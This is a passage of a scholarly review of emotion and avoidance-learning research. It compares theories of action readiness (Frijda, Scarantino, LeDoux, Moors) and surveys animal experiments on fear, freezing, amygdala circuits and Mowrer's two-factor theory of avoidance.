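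### Fixed programs or prioritised tendencies?

Frijda's idea has changed how some theorists think about evolved emotions. In the older view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed, fear and anger are *affect programs*, inherited mechanisms that link important kinds of events to responses. Learning can change what starts a program, but the response is relatively fixed. Fear, for example, should bring a typical facial expression, bodily changes and certain actions. Each emotion should therefore have its own bodily signature, but decades of research have failed to demonstrate such signatures.

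Some psychologists, including Lisa Feldman Barrett, conclude that no such programs exist. Scarantino (2018), in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, keeps the programs but drops the fixed output, because dangers vary too much for one set response to deal with them. On this view, evolution supplied a prioritised tendency to act, and learning can change both what triggers it and which response it produces. The idea of priority comes from Frijda's concept of control precedence. Scarantino makes an exception for emergencies that demand an instant response, such as a suddenly looming object, but the flight of mice to a remembered shelter suggests that this exception is narrow.

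Scarantino also restricts the theory to "basic fear", a narrower category than everything people call fear, much as memory researchers separated short-term from long-term memory. This is a reasonable answer to studies that lump different kinds of fear together. But without an independent way to recognise basic fear, a defender could dismiss any case that doesn't fit the theory as some other kind of fear. Scarantino accepts that the new category must support scientific generalisations to be justified. Since the theory no longer requires a bodily signature, its defence depends heavily on showing that the tendency takes priority.

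### How close is this to LeDoux?

Scarantino and LeDoux largely agree on the mechanism of defence. Both think that evolved circuits below the cortex organise defence and that conscious feelings depend on other circuits. Both also describe two levels of control, in which a specialised mechanism puts the whole animal into a defensive state and more general cognitive processes then fit its behaviour to the circumstances.

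LeDoux and Scarantino differ more over the immediate output. For LeDoux, a trigger releases hard-wired reactions. Other processes can regulate the timing and intensity of these reactions, but most of the flexibility comes from learned actions. Scarantino makes the tendency to act central and treats the instant response as a rare case. Scarantino also notes that LeDoux is more hesitant to say that the defensive state itself causes behaviour. This difference matters because a state that merely accompanied the responses could not explain why one act replaces another.

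Their dispute about the word "fear" is a separate matter. LeDoux wants a theory of emotion to explain feelings, whereas Scarantino wants it to explain what moves people to act. Scarantino points out that everyday speech also treats fear as a motive, as when someone says that a man shot a bear because he was afraid.

LeDoux's 2012 paper also describes something very like control precedence. When a survival circuit becomes active, LeDoux writes, some responses rise in priority, attention turns to relevant stimuli, and the animal suppresses eating, drinking and sex. This priority has limits, since a hungry enough animal will eventually leave safety to look for food. If a threat doesn't interrupt feeding, an observer should therefore check how hungry the animal is before concluding that it is not in a defensive state.

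For the global state in that paper, however, LeDoux draws on the "central motive state" of Clifford Morgan, Donald Hebb and Dalbir Bindra rather than adopting Frijda's theory. He cites Frijda's 1986 book twice, once in a long list of writers on what emotion is and once in a list on appraisal, where he warns that what psychologists call automatic appraisal probably covers more than the stimulus processing of survival circuits. The two theories do share a source, C. R. Gallistel's 1980 book *The Organization of Action*, which both papers cite on states that prepare an animal for several kinds of behaviour or mobilise its brain.

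### Moors's rival account

If several acts can serve one aim, something has to choose between them. Moors, Boddez and De Houwer, in *The power of goal-directed processes*, propose that the choice depends on expected outcomes from the start. They distinguish two kinds of process by what the agent represents. In a *stimulus-driven* process, a stimulus S activates a stored link to a response R:

S → [S–R] → R

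In a *goal-directed* process, the agent represents at least one possible response together with an outcome O, the value v of that outcome, and how likely the response is to bring it about. With two options, the sequence is:

S → [S:R₁–O₁ᵛ] [S:R₂–O₂ᵛ] → [R₁] → R₁

The square brackets enclose what the agent represents. An option's expected utility is the value of its outcome multiplied by the expectancy of getting it, and the option with the highest expected utility activates the tendency to act. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of reaching safety by running and a 90% chance by hiding. If the options are otherwise equal, hiding has the higher expected utility, so it should activate the tendency to hide.

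On these definitions, Moors and colleagues class appraisal theories of emotion as stimulus-driven, even though appraisals can be abstract. Such theories link a pattern of appraisals, for instance "bad for me and hard to control", to a tendency such as fleeing, without requiring the agent to work out whether fleeing would help. But a threat can be so hard to control that fleeing is impossible, and a situation may be easy to handle, but only by leaving.

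Many theorists allow for such cases by adding a second step, in which a slower goal-directed process corrects the first impulse. Moors and colleagues reply that goal-directed processes can be fast too, especially when there are few options to compare. In one gambling experiment they cite, people chose the better options before they could say which ones were better. Stimuli shown too briefly for people to notice have also influenced them, but only when the stimuli were relevant to their goals. Moors and colleagues infer that goal-directed processes are the default and usually determine what people do. They give stimulus-driven processes a smaller role, mainly when time or attention is extremely short or when the goal is too general to specify the next movement. For example, a driver whose only active goal is to get to work may take the usual turn despite knowing roadworks have closed the road.

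These findings show that fast goal-directed processing is possible, but not that it causes most emotional behaviour. The signs of control precedence cannot settle the question either, because Moors's account also predicts persistence and resumption. In that account, the agent keeps comparing the situation with its goal until the two match. Moors and colleagues are willing to use Frijda's control precedence to define emotional action, but they dispute how the tendency arises.

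### Measuring readiness before anyone moves

Researchers have looked for ways to measure readiness before a person acts, because by then a slower process may already have corrected the first impulse. Some have asked whether pleasant and unpleasant stimuli automatically speed up particular arm movements. In *Approach and Avoidance During Routine Behavior and During Surprise*, Schützwohl (2018) notes that there is little evidence of this during routine tasks, especially when people do not have to judge the stimuli. Schützwohl proposed that a surprising threat interrupts the routine and favours avoidance, and found that both the surprise and the pleasantness of the event mattered. The weak results in routine tasks count against a fixed link between an emotion and a muscle movement, but much less against Frijda's view, which expects one aim to lead to different movements.

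Another method is transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull. A pulse over the part of the brain that controls a hand makes a muscle in that hand twitch. According to *Emotional stimuli modulate readiness for action* (2010), the size of the twitch reflects how excitable the pathway from brain to muscle is at that moment. Most such studies have measured a general rise or fall in excitability, which does not show whether the person is ready to flee, to fight or to do something else.

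Moors, Fini and colleagues (2019), in *The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies*, tried to solve this problem by teaching thirty students to fight with one hand and flee with the other. The students played a street artist guarding a hat full of money. They could beat a fast but weak thief by fighting and a slow but strong thief by fleeing. A third thief, fast and strong, always took a euro. The students had high control over both beatable thieves, so if high control simply leads to fighting, they should have been ready to fight either one. If expected outcomes matter, they should have been ready to flee from the slow thief.

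When the students could choose, they fought the weak thief on 98.6% of trials and fled from the slow one on 99.2%. Against the unbeatable thief they fought on 32%, fled on 28% and missed the deadline on 40%. These choices fit the goal-directed account, but the students also had time to correct a first impulse, so the choices don't rule one out. The crucial measurement came on other trials, when the students only watched and the pulse came 450 milliseconds after the thief appeared.

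On those trials, the training had no detectable effect on the twitches. Moors and colleagues then reasoned that people naturally approach with the right hand and avoid with the left, and that the short training had not overridden this tendency, so they recoded the right hand as the fighting hand and the left as the fleeing hand for everyone. With this coding, the results matched the goal-directed prediction. For the weak thief, the average normalised twitch was 1.05 in the right hand and 0.99 in the left, and for the slow thief it was 0.95 in the right and 1.05 in the left.

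The recoding makes this weak evidence. Half the students had learned to flee with the right hand, yet the analysis counts a larger twitch in that hand as readiness to fight. The timing is also a problem, because a stimulus-driven tendency could have come and gone within 450 milliseconds. The students had also practised the correct response to each thief, so a face might have come to cue a response directly. Moors and colleagues answer that such a link would still depend on the overall goal of keeping the money, but they call their evidence inconclusive.

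Even a clear result would not have refuted Frijda, because the experiment tested only one link, from control to fighting or fleeing. Frijda's appraisal also includes which actions the situation allows. For example, a person can get away from a slow thief. *Emotion in Action* (2017) brings the two accounts even closer. It starts from Frijda's theory but adds a step in which the agent assigns values to the possible actions before becoming ready for one of them.

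To separate Moors's account from the 2014 version of Frijda's, an experimenter would need a situation that invites one action when a different action works better. A threatened person or animal could face a conspicuous exit that experience has shown to be useless and a less obvious one that works. Moors's account predicts that the earliest measurable tendency will usually be towards the exit that works. A first tendency towards the conspicuous exit, followed by a correction, would support the view that what the surroundings offer selects the tendency. In people, pulses at several times, some well before 450 milliseconds, could show which tendency comes first.

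The experiment should also offer more than one possible action. Moors and colleagues criticise studies that measure aggression by how much hot sauce or loud noise people give an opponent when no other response is available, because these people may be ready to act in any way they can. Their own theory has a related problem. If a response persists after one of its outcomes loses its value, they can suggest that it serves another, unmeasured outcome. That suggestion can be tested only if the experimenter names the other outcome and changes it too.

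## Was the response learned from its consequences?

Moors's account assumes that an agent expects particular outcomes from particular responses. An animal can learn these expectations from experience, but it may then behave exactly like an animal that has only learned what a warning predicts. Suppose a dog lifts its paw when a buzzer sounds. It may do so because the buzzer predicts a shock to the paw, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a metronome that predicted food, or because lifting the paw has prevented the shock. The warning, the movement and its timing are the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to change what lifting the paw brings about and see whether the dog keeps doing it.

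### From Bekhterev's dogs to guinea pigs in a wheel

In the early twentieth century, the Russian neurologist Vladimir Bekhterev gave dogs a signal and then a shock, and the dogs began to bend a leg at the signal. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) explains that early psychologists took this for a Pavlovian reflex because the leg moved after the signal and before the shock. The paper also describes two differences from Pavlov's procedure. Salivating is an automatic response to food, but bending the leg was usually a voluntary movement that the experimenter had chosen. Bending the leg also cancelled the shock, whereas Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated. An experimenter can easily introduce such a cancellation by accident; for example, if the shock comes through a plate under the paw, a dog that lifts its paw breaks the circuit.

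Brogden, Lipman and Culler (1938) compared the two arrangements by putting guinea pigs in a wheel and sounding a tone two seconds before a shock. One group was shocked whatever the animals did, while animals in the other group could cancel the shock by turning the wheel during the tone. Within about eight days, the animals that could avoid the shock were running on every trial. The others never reached that level and tended to sit still. A coded index of conditioning research, *AE Interdep Current C Var*, lists a similar result from 1935, in which rats learned to run at a buzzer sooner if running prevented the shock.

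The guinea pigs that could avoid the shock by running ran more than those that always got it. If guinea pigs ran only because the tone predicted shock, the result should have been the opposite. The tone predicted shock perfectly for the animals that always got it, whereas each successful run in the avoidance group meant a tone without a shock, which ordinarily weakens a Pavlovian response.

However, the two groups also differed in how many shocks they received. Animals that cannot avoid shock get more of it, which can increase freezing, so some of the guinea pigs may have been too frozen to run. Some of their shocks must also have come just after they started to run, which could have discouraged running. The ability to avoid shock also doesn't always make a difference. The same index lists a 1978 experiment in which goldfish learned to shuttle equally well whether or not shuttling affected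 the shock. The signal was a light turning on, and they may have learned equally well because goldfish tend to swim away from light.

### Separating prediction from consequence

In an omission test, a signal predicts an outcome, but responding to the signal cancels that outcome. Pigeons start to peck a lit key if the light regularly precedes food, even though pecking does not produce the food. In the best-known omission test, David and Harriet Williams (1969) made each peck cancel the food, and many of their pigeons still pecked persistently. The food could not have been rewarding the pecks, because it came only when the pigeons did not peck.

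When the stimulus is a threat, the experimenter can shock the animal for responding. According to Campese and colleagues, rats keep freezing even when they are shocked for it, and some researchers conclude that freezing is not instrumental. This evidence is less convincing than the pigeon result because rats freeze in places where they have been shocked, so the punishment may keep renewing the behaviour it is supposed to suppress.

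A response that fades under an omission test is also hard to interpret. When pecks cancel food, the light predicts food less well, so even a purely Pavlovian response should weaken. A response that persists might be a habit the animal originally learned from the response's consequences. Running the test from the first day of training avoids this second problem, because no habit has had time to form.

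An experimenter can remove the difference in shocks between Brogden's two groups by training animals in pairs. The master in each pair can prevent the shock, while its yoked partner gets the same tones and shocks at the same moments, whatever it does. LeDoux's laboratory trained nine masters and nine yoked partners in the shuttle box for three days, then gave every rat ten tones without shock. Any rat could turn the tone off by crossing. The masters crossed more often. Since their partners had the same history of tones and shocks, that history alone cannot explain the difference.

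Yoking also works when there are no shocks during the instrumental training. In an experiment that Campese and colleagues describe, rats first learned that a tone predicted shock. Later, some of them could turn the tone off by rearing on their hind legs. These rats reared increasingly often during the session, but their yoked partners did not. Freezing declined in both groups during training, so reduced freezing alone does not explain the increase in rearing. The next day, the rats that had been able to turn off the tone still reared more than their partners, but this difference is harder to interpret because freezing had returned in the partners.

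Russell Church pointed out in 1964 that yoking, which gives a master and its partner the same shocks, can produce a difference between them even if neither learns from consequences. An animal's readiness to run varies from moment to moment. In an avoidance task, the master gets a shock only when it has just failed to run, which is when it is likely to be sluggish. Its partner gets the shock at a moment unrelated to its own state. If a shock rouses a sluggish animal more than an alert one, masters will run more than their partners even if neither has learned that running helps. Partners may also learn that nothing they do makes a difference, and then stop trying.

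The experimenter may also have chosen a response that a shock or its warning would produce anyway. Training opposite responses can rule this out. If half the dogs have to lift a paw at the buzzer and the other half have to press the paw down, and both groups learn, no single inborn response to the buzzer explains the results. But training some rats to run and others to stay still would prove little, because rats already do both when in danger.

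An arbitrary response, such as pressing a lever, serves a similar purpose, but rats can press a lever by accident. In one set of experiments, rats that jumped and reared more early in training also pressed the lever more, which suggests that some presses were by-products of their reactions to shock. A follow-up found no significant correlation between these movements and lever pressing when the lever was about 3 or 17 centimetres high. Failure to learn an arbitrary response is even harder to interpret, because the animal may be insensitive to the consequences or may freeze too much to make the response and discover them.

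### Bolles's case against learned avoidance

In 1970, the American psychologist Robert Bolles argued that effective defences must already be part of an animal's repertoire when it first meets a predator. To learn a defence by trial and error in the wild, a mouse would have to survive several attacks, get a similar warning shortly before each one, and happen to respond correctly often enough to learn from its success. Owls do not give such warnings, and a mouse that responds wrongly may not live to try again. Bolles called these ready-made defences *species-specific defence reactions*. In rats, they include fleeing, freezing and fighting.

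Later research supports the claim that animals can have such defences without experience. Campese and colleagues describe a 1980 study by Hirsch and Bolles of two strains of deer mice that had been away from their natural habitats for two generations. Each strain still responded in specific ways to the predator from its ancestral habitat, and fared better against that predator than against an unfamiliar one. Squirrels that had long lived on a mountain, isolated from snakes, also kept their defences against snakes.

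Bolles then argued that danger narrows an animal's behaviour to these reactions. A frightened rat does not try out things at random. It flees, freezes or fights, and an experimenter who requires something else may wait a very long time to see it. This would explain why rats learn some avoidance responses far more quickly than others:

| Required response | How quickly rats learn it |
|---|---|
| Jumping out of the box | After one or two shocks |
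| Crossing a shuttle box | Usually about three daily sessions of 30 trials |
| Pressing a lever | Some fail after several thousand trials |

Jumping out takes the rat away from the danger, as flight normally does. Crossing a shuttle box also involves running, but the rat has to run back into a compartment where it has been shocked. Pressing a lever resembles none of the rat's inborn defences. Similarly, pigeons flap and jump when shocked, which can work a treadle, but they also tilt their heads in a way that interferes with pecking a key.

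On this view, a rat in a shuttle box learns through Pavlovian conditioning that the tone is a threat, but it does not acquire a new response. The tone triggers the rat's inborn defences. In Bolles's original version, shock then suppresses the defences that fail, such as freezing, and the rat flees instead. Crossing the box would then be inborn flight with a learned trigger. Research on rats bred to be good or poor at shuttle-box avoidance similarly attributed most of their performance to Pavlovian conditioning of each strain's main defensive response. The rats learned quickly when that response suited the task.

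An experiment described by Krypotos and colleagues suggests that Pavlovian learning can also produce a tendency to avoid in people. Participants saw pictures of one object with shock and pictures of another without it. The experimenters then removed the shock electrodes and asked participants to make symbolic approach and avoidance responses to the pictures. Participants were faster when told to avoid the picture that had come with shock and approach the other one than when told to do the reverse. Their responses had never prevented a shock or removed a picture, so they could not have learned this tendency from its consequences. But the experiment measured how fast people responded to instructions, and did not show that they would choose to avoid.

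Bolles's argument about the wild shows that animals cannot rely entirely on trial and error, but they could still learn from an attack they survive, and especially from dozens of survivable shocks in a laboratory. The speed of learning is also weaker evidence than it seems, because inborn tendencies can make a response easier to learn without being the only thing that produces it. Campese and colleagues note that animals learn some responses for food more easily than others, too.

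Other findings are harder to reconcile with Bolles's theory. Kamin (1956) and Herrnstein and Hineline (1966) found that learning was affected by whether crossing or pressing ended the warning or prevented shock. A later experiment separated learned flight from learned escape. Rats that heard a tone before each shock later froze at the tone but did not flee, whereas rats that heard it during the shock later fled but did not freeze. Both groups learned a response that let them get away from the tone. In the first group, this response could not simply have been flight triggered by the tone, because the tone did not make those rats flee.

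Bolles's explanation of how freezing disappears is also doubtful. It depends on shock suppressing freezing, but rats keep freezing when experimenters punish them for it. Something else must enable a rat that starts out frozen to cross the box.

### What brain lesions add

If crossing is an inborn reaction with a learned trigger, damage that removes such reactions should also remove crossing. But damage to the central nucleus, which rats need in order to freeze at the tone, left crossing intact, while damage to the lateral or basal nucleus impaired it. The rats in *The role of amygdala nuclei* (2010) had stopped improving at avoidance before the damage, so the damage impaired their ability to perform the response, not to learn it.

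Damaging a brain region with an electric current also destroys nerve fibres passing through it. The experimenters therefore also damaged the lateral and basal nuclei with a chemical that kills cells but spares these fibres, and this damage also impaired avoidance.

The same division appears when there is no warning tone. In *Sidman avoidance*, shocks come at regular intervals and each crossing postpones the next one. The LeDoux Lab (2009) damaged one of the three nuclei in rats, then gave them eight training sessions. According to Campese and colleagues, damage to the lateral or basal nucleus impaired learning, while damage to the central nucleus did not. The basal nucleus therefore matters both for learning to cross and for crossing once the rat has learned to, at least before extended training makes avoidance independent of the amygdala.

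The avoidance pathway continues from the basal nucleus to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that links motivation to movement. In the yoked experiment described earlier, the researchers counted recently active cells in the shell, the outer part of the nucleus accumbens. The masters averaged 311 such cells and their partners 176, although both had received the same shocks.

LeDoux's laboratory also temporarily silenced the shell in 13 trained rats with the drug muscimol. These rats avoided much less than 13 rats given an inactive fluid. Both groups crossed about 1.5 times a minute between trials, so the drug had not simply made the rats less mobile. Silencing the core, the neighbouring part of the nucleus accumbens, had no detectable effect, but each group had only six rats, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

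The researchers tested whether the basal nucleus and the shell work together by silencing the basal nucleus on one side of the brain and the shell on the other. This left one of each working but largely disconnected from each other. Avoidance was impaired more in these rats than in rats with both regions silenced on the same side, which still had an intact connection on the other side.

Silencing the shell did not reduce freezing in rats that had learned only that the tone predicted shock. So damage to the central nucleus impairs freezing but spares avoidance, and silencing the shell does the reverse. Together, these results suggest that avoidance is not simply more demanding than freezing. If it were, many kinds of damage would impair avoidance first, but none should abolish freezing while leaving avoidance intact.

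But Bolles thought crossing was flight, so evidence that it is not freezing does not refute his view. LeDoux and Daw reply that the circuit for conditioned flight overlaps with the one for freezing, and that both differ from the circuit for avoidance. They add that inborn flight is a stereotyped burst of activity that looks quite different from ordinary avoidance responses. If crossing were conditioned flight, and conditioned flight needs the central nucleus, rats with damage there should have stopped crossing, but they did not.

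The lesion results are good evidence against one Pavlovian explanation, that crossing is conditioned flight, but they do not establish that the rat learned crossing from its consequences. Lesions show which regions a response depends on, and a response that does not depend on the central nucleus could still have been learned by Pavlovian conditioning. Campese and colleagues argue that avoidance involves distinctive processes whether or not it is truly instrumental. The yoked experiments are more direct evidence of what the rat learned.

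### How crossing replaces freezing

Successful avoidance requires suppressing freezing, and the infralimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, appears to do this in the shuttle box. In LeDoux's laboratory, eight rats with damage there froze more at the tone and avoided less over five daily sessions than eight rats given a sham operation. Damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex affected neither freezing nor avoidance. Seven rats with damage to the central nucleus froze less and avoided more than seven control rats, but only during the first session.

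Infralimbic damage also increased activity in the central nucleus when the rats heard the tone. This suggests that the infralimbic cortex normally restrains the central nucleus, probably through inhibitory cells between them. Rats still need this restraint after they have learned the task. Silencing the infralimbic cortex before the fifth session made trained rats freeze more and avoid less that day, but they recovered the next day.

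The infralimbic cortex also suppresses freezing when the rat has no chance to avoid. After three days of avoidance training, rats froze relatively little when they heard the tone in a different chamber with nowhere to cross to. Silencing the infralimbic cortex made them freeze much more. Avoidance training had therefore reduced the freezing reaction to the tone itself, and not only by making the rats run instead. So if a trained rat freezes little outside the shuttle box, the tone may still signal danger.

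The central nucleus may also interfere with avoidance in ways other than causing freezing. After the first session, the experimenters injected it with a drug that blocks lasting memories from forming. The next day, the rats avoided more but froze no less than control rats. The central nucleus may store something else that works against crossing, or the measure of freezing may have missed a smaller change in the rats' reactions.

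Rats that fail to avoid provide the clearest evidence that freezing competes with avoidance. *The role of amygdala nuclei* reports that damage to the central amygdala made such rats avoid immediately, after three days of training had failed. The speed of the change suggests that freezing had been blocking a response they had already learned, or could learn almost at once. Laughlin and colleagues got a similar result without surgery by lengthening the warning. A rat that doesn't cross may still have learned from the consequences of crossing, so an observer should try to reduce its freezing before concluding that it hasn't.

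*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* reports that damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala makes no difference to rats that already avoid well, as one would expect if they had little freezing left to remove. In experiments on the cells in this nucleus that contain the chemical somatostatin, stimulating the cells impaired avoidance and inhibiting them improved it, which locates the interference more precisely. According to the same paper, when a threat is highly imminent, an animal can avoid it only if something suppresses the central nucleus.

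### Newer tasks and a less tidy picture

Freezing is less of an obstacle in *platform-mediated avoidance*. A rat pressing a bar for food hears a tone that warns of shock, and it can avoid the shock by stepping onto a nearby platform. It can freeze there safely, so an experimenter can measure avoidance and freezing on the same trial. The rat also has to give up food to avoid the shock, so the task resembles foraging under threat more closely than the shuttle box does.

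Bravo-Rivera and colleagues (2014) trained rats on this task for ten days and then silenced different brain regions. Silencing the ventral striatum or the lateral and basal amygdala impaired avoidance, as in the shuttle box. Silencing the prelimbic cortex also impaired avoidance, but silencing the infralimbic cortex did not, which is the reverse of the shuttle box results for these two regions.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. A platform is always safe, whereas a rat in a shuttle box must enter a compartment where it has received shocks. If the infralimbic cortex helps mainly by suppressing freezing, it should matter less when freezing does not interfere with avoidance. But the rats in the platform task also had more training, and experimenters silenced their prelimbic cortex after training, whereas they damaged that of the shuttle-box rats before training. Nobody can tell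 from these experiments which difference is responsible.

The platform task also shows that avoidance and freezing do not always change in opposite directions. Silencing the ventral striatum reduced avoidance and increased freezing, as expected if the two compete. But silencing the prelimbic cortex reduced avoidance without changing freezing. Silencing the lateral and basal amygdala reduced both, probably because the rats had lost the connection between tone and shock on which both responses depend.

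Some newer tasks measure "avoidance" that the animal may never have learned from its consequences. In *Lateral and Basal Amygdala Account for Opposite Behavioral Responses*, rats learned that a tone predicted shock, and a month later heard it from one end of an unfamiliar apparatus. The 15 conditioned rats spent more time at the far end, and less time near the sound, than 13 unconditioned rats. The task measures movement away from a threat, but no earlier training had taught the rats that moving away would help. Their response could be inborn flight with a learned trigger, as Bolles proposed. The study also found that the lateral and basal nuclei have opposite effects on how rats respond to these old memories, so the two do not always work together as they seem to in the shuttle box.

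*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* adds four regions to the known avoidance circuit: the prelimbic cortex, the paraventricular thalamus, the ventral pallidum and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which responds to uncertain threats. Moderately trained avoidance depends on all four. Several of them are also important for responses to reward, so their activity during a crossing would not be enough to show that the crossing was avoidance.

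Tests of motivation produce the results that are hardest to fit into a simple division between a central nucleus for reactions and a basal nucleus for actions. In *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, a tone that the rat learned to associate with shock outside its avoidance training makes it cross more often during Sidman avoidance.

Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, found that a threatening tone no longer increases avoidance after damage to either the lateral or the central nucleus of the amygdala. The tone still increases avoidance after damage to the basal nucleus, although rats need that nucleus to learn the avoidance response. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, also concluded that the tone's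 effect requires the central nucleus.

The central nucleus can therefore stop a rat from crossing by making it freeze, or make it cross more often once it has learned to cross. A change in crossing after damage to the central nucleus could reflect the loss of either effect, so it does not show that crossing is a Pavlovian reaction.

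## What keeps an avoidance response going

A rat that crosses the shuttle box on every trial gets no more shocks. When it crosses, the tone stops and nothing else happens until the next trial. If consequences keep the rat crossing, they are hard to identify, because almost everything else a rat does is also followed by a period in which nothing happens.

The obvious answer is that the absence of shock reinforces crossing. Krypotos and colleagues explain that psychologists resisted this answer in the first half of the twentieth century because the behaviourists who dominated the field wanted to account for behaviour by events that had happened, not by a shock that had been prevented.

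Avoidance can also continue for hundreds of trials after the last shock. By contrast, a rat that presses a lever for food usually quits fairly soon after the food stops, a decline psychologists call *extinction*. A theory of avoidance therefore has to explain both what strengthens the response and why it lasts.

### Mowrer's two factors

The American psychologist Orval Hobart Mowrer proposed the most influential answer in 1947. The first factor in his theory is Pavlovian conditioning, which makes the rat afraid of the tone because shock has followed it. The second is instrumental learning, in which crossing turns off the tone or takes the rat away from it, and the resulting fall in fear reinforces crossing. The reinforcer is therefore an event that happens on every successful trial, rather than the absence of shock. In Mowrer's view, the rat is escaping from the tone, and preventing the shock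 is a by-product.

The theory agreed with what many psychologists already believed at the time, that all reinforcement came from reducing a drive such as hunger. Neal Miller applied that idea to avoidance more strictly than Mowrer did, attributing even the learning of fear to drive reduction. Mowrer thought that pairing the tone with shock was enough to produce fear, and Krypotos and colleagues judge that Mowrer's version fitted the data better.

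Miller nevertheless supplied the best-known evidence for the second factor. His apparatus, described in 1948, had a white compartment with an electrified floor and a black compartment without one. Rats received shocks in the white compartment and learned to run through an open door into the black one. Miller then stopped the shocks and closed the door, which a rat could now open only by turning a small wheel. Thirteen of the 25 rats learned to do this and became quicker with practice. When Miller disconnected the wheel and made a bar open the door instead, these rats stopped turning the wheel and learned to press the bar.

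Ending a shock could not have taught the rats to turn the wheel, because they received no shocks in that part of the experiment. Something about leaving the white compartment must have reinforced the response. Miller thought it was the fall in fear, but the rats had also always been safe in the black compartment. They may have been turning the wheel to reach safety as much as to reduce fear, and the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

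In 1956, Leon Kamin tested a more specific claim by separating two usual effects of crossing, ending the warning and preventing the shock. Crossing did both for one group of rats, only ended the warning for a second, only prevented the shock for a third, and did neither for a fourth. The first group avoided best and the fourth worst, with the others in between. Ending the warning therefore helps reinforce crossing, as Mowrer claimed, but so does preventing the shock, which is incidental in his theory. A defender of the theory can answer that when crossing only prevented the shock, the warning still ended a few seconds later, and so did the fear.

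How much ending the warning matters also depends on the response. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, part of a textbook on learning, ending the warning matters little when the animal can avoid harm by a natural defence such as running, as Bolles would expect. Feedback from the response becomes more important when the required response is less natural.

### Dogs that kept jumping

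The persistence of avoidance is harder to explain with Mowrer's theory. In the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and his colleagues trained dogs to jump over a barrier when a warning signal came on, ten seconds before a very strong shock. The dogs generally learned after a few shocks. The experimenters then turned the shock off and continued with ten trials a day. After 200 trials without shock, the dogs were still jumping, and they tended to jump sooner than they had at the end of training.

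According to Mowrer's theory, this should not happen. Each trial now presents the warning without shock, so the dogs' fear of it should fade. Jumping would then relieve less fear, so it should lose its reinforcement and become slower and less frequent.

Krypotos and colleagues take the result as evidence that avoidance can continue without fear. But jumping was not a separate measure of fear, and a dog that jumps within two seconds gets little exposure to the warning and never stays until the moment when the shock used to arrive. In 1954, Solomon and Lyman Wynne used this point to defend two-factor theory. In their view, a dog that jumps quickly gets away before much fear can develop, so the fear has little chance to extinguish. If the dog is slow on a later trial, the fear returns, and relief strengthens the jump again. They called this the conservation of anxiety. They also suggested that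 very intense shocks cause fear that never disappears completely.

The experimenters tried to break the cycle by blocking the dogs' way with a glass barrier, so that the dogs had to stay with the warning and find out that no shock came. Most dogs jumped again when the experimenters removed the glass. Shocking the dogs for jumping did not stop most of them either, and some jumped more vigorously. The two procedures usually worked only when combined. Conserved fear could explain why a dog jumps on an ordinary trial, but it does not easily explain why so many kept jumping after they had stayed with the warning unharmed.

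### Fear can fall while avoidance stays strong

Kamin, Brimer and Black (1963) measured fear separately from avoidance. They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for food. They then trained different groups in a shuttle box until the rats had avoided shock 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. Finally, they presented the shuttle-box warning while the rats were pressing the lever again. A frightening stimulus makes a rat press less, so they used the size of this reduction as the measure of fear.

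The warning disrupted pressing less in the rats that had reached 27 avoidances than in rats with less training, so the most reliable avoiders were not the most afraid. In two-factor theory, fear is both the motive for crossing and the source of its reinforcement. The theory does not strictly require the strength of avoidance to match the level of fear, but a large fall in fear should eventually weaken the response.

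The warning still suppressed pressing somewhat after 27 avoidances, so a defender of the theory can argue that a little fear is enough. That may be true, but the theory is then harder to test unless someone specifies how much fear is needed. Another defence treats fear as a central state or an expectation of harm, which need not show in an animal's outward responses. The infralimbic experiments give this some support, because they suggest that avoidance training can suppress freezing while the animal still associates the tone with danger. Kamin and colleagues' measure may partly reflect that kind of suppression.

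Two-factor theory has also influenced the treatment of anxiety. In exposure therapy, a patient repeatedly faces a feared situation, and therapists have often advised patients to stay until their fear declines. The theory implies that if patients left while still very afraid, relief would reinforce leaving. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved by similar amounts whether they ended sessions with high or low fear. These results count against that advice, but they do not rule out that relief helped teach the patients to avoid the situation originally.

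### Avoidance without a warning signal

In Sidman avoidance, no tone or light comes before the shock, so Mowrer's original theory had no obvious source of fear for the response to reduce. His defenders proposed that time could act as a warning. The longer a rat goes without responding, the closer the next shock is, so the sensations that go with a long pause should become frightening. Responding postpones the shock and replaces those sensations with less frightening ones.

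Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline (1966) designed a task in which timing was much less useful to the rat. Shocks came at random, and pressing a lever changed only how likely they were. In one arrangement, a rat that had not pressed had a 30% chance of shock every two seconds. A press lowered the chance to 10% until the next shock, after which it returned to 30%. A rat could therefore press and receive a shock two seconds later, or do nothing and go without shock for a while. Still, 17 of 18 rats learned to press, although some took a very long time.

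Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that a lower frequency of shock can reinforce a response directly, without any change in fear. Their proposal describes the result well, but an animal would have to connect each lever press with an average shock rate that becomes apparent only over many shocks.

James Dinsmoor offered an explanation closer to Mowrer's. Pressing a lever produces sensations, including the feel of the lever and the sound it makes. On average, the time without shock is longer after these sensations than after other behaviour, so they should become relatively safe stimuli, and producing them should be reinforcing. Herrnstein objected that one can explain almost anything by appealing to stimuli that nobody can observe or control. The objection is reasonable, but experimenters can test whether an external signal added to the response works as Dinsmoor's theory predicts.

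### Safety signals

A *safety signal* is a stimulus an animal has learned to associate with the absence of an expected harm. If such signals are rewarding, the rat escapes a frightening tone and also produces something it values. Weisman and Litner (1969) found that rats changed how often they responded in order to produce a tone they had learned to associate with safety. In a 1969 experiment by Robert Rescorla, animals could stop a shock in either of two ways, and they preferred the one that also produced a safety signal.

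The feedback-tone experiment by Sears and colleagues supports the same idea. Pairing the tone with shock affected crossing in the moderately trained males, which suggests that the tone's value as a safety signal had been helping to maintain the response.

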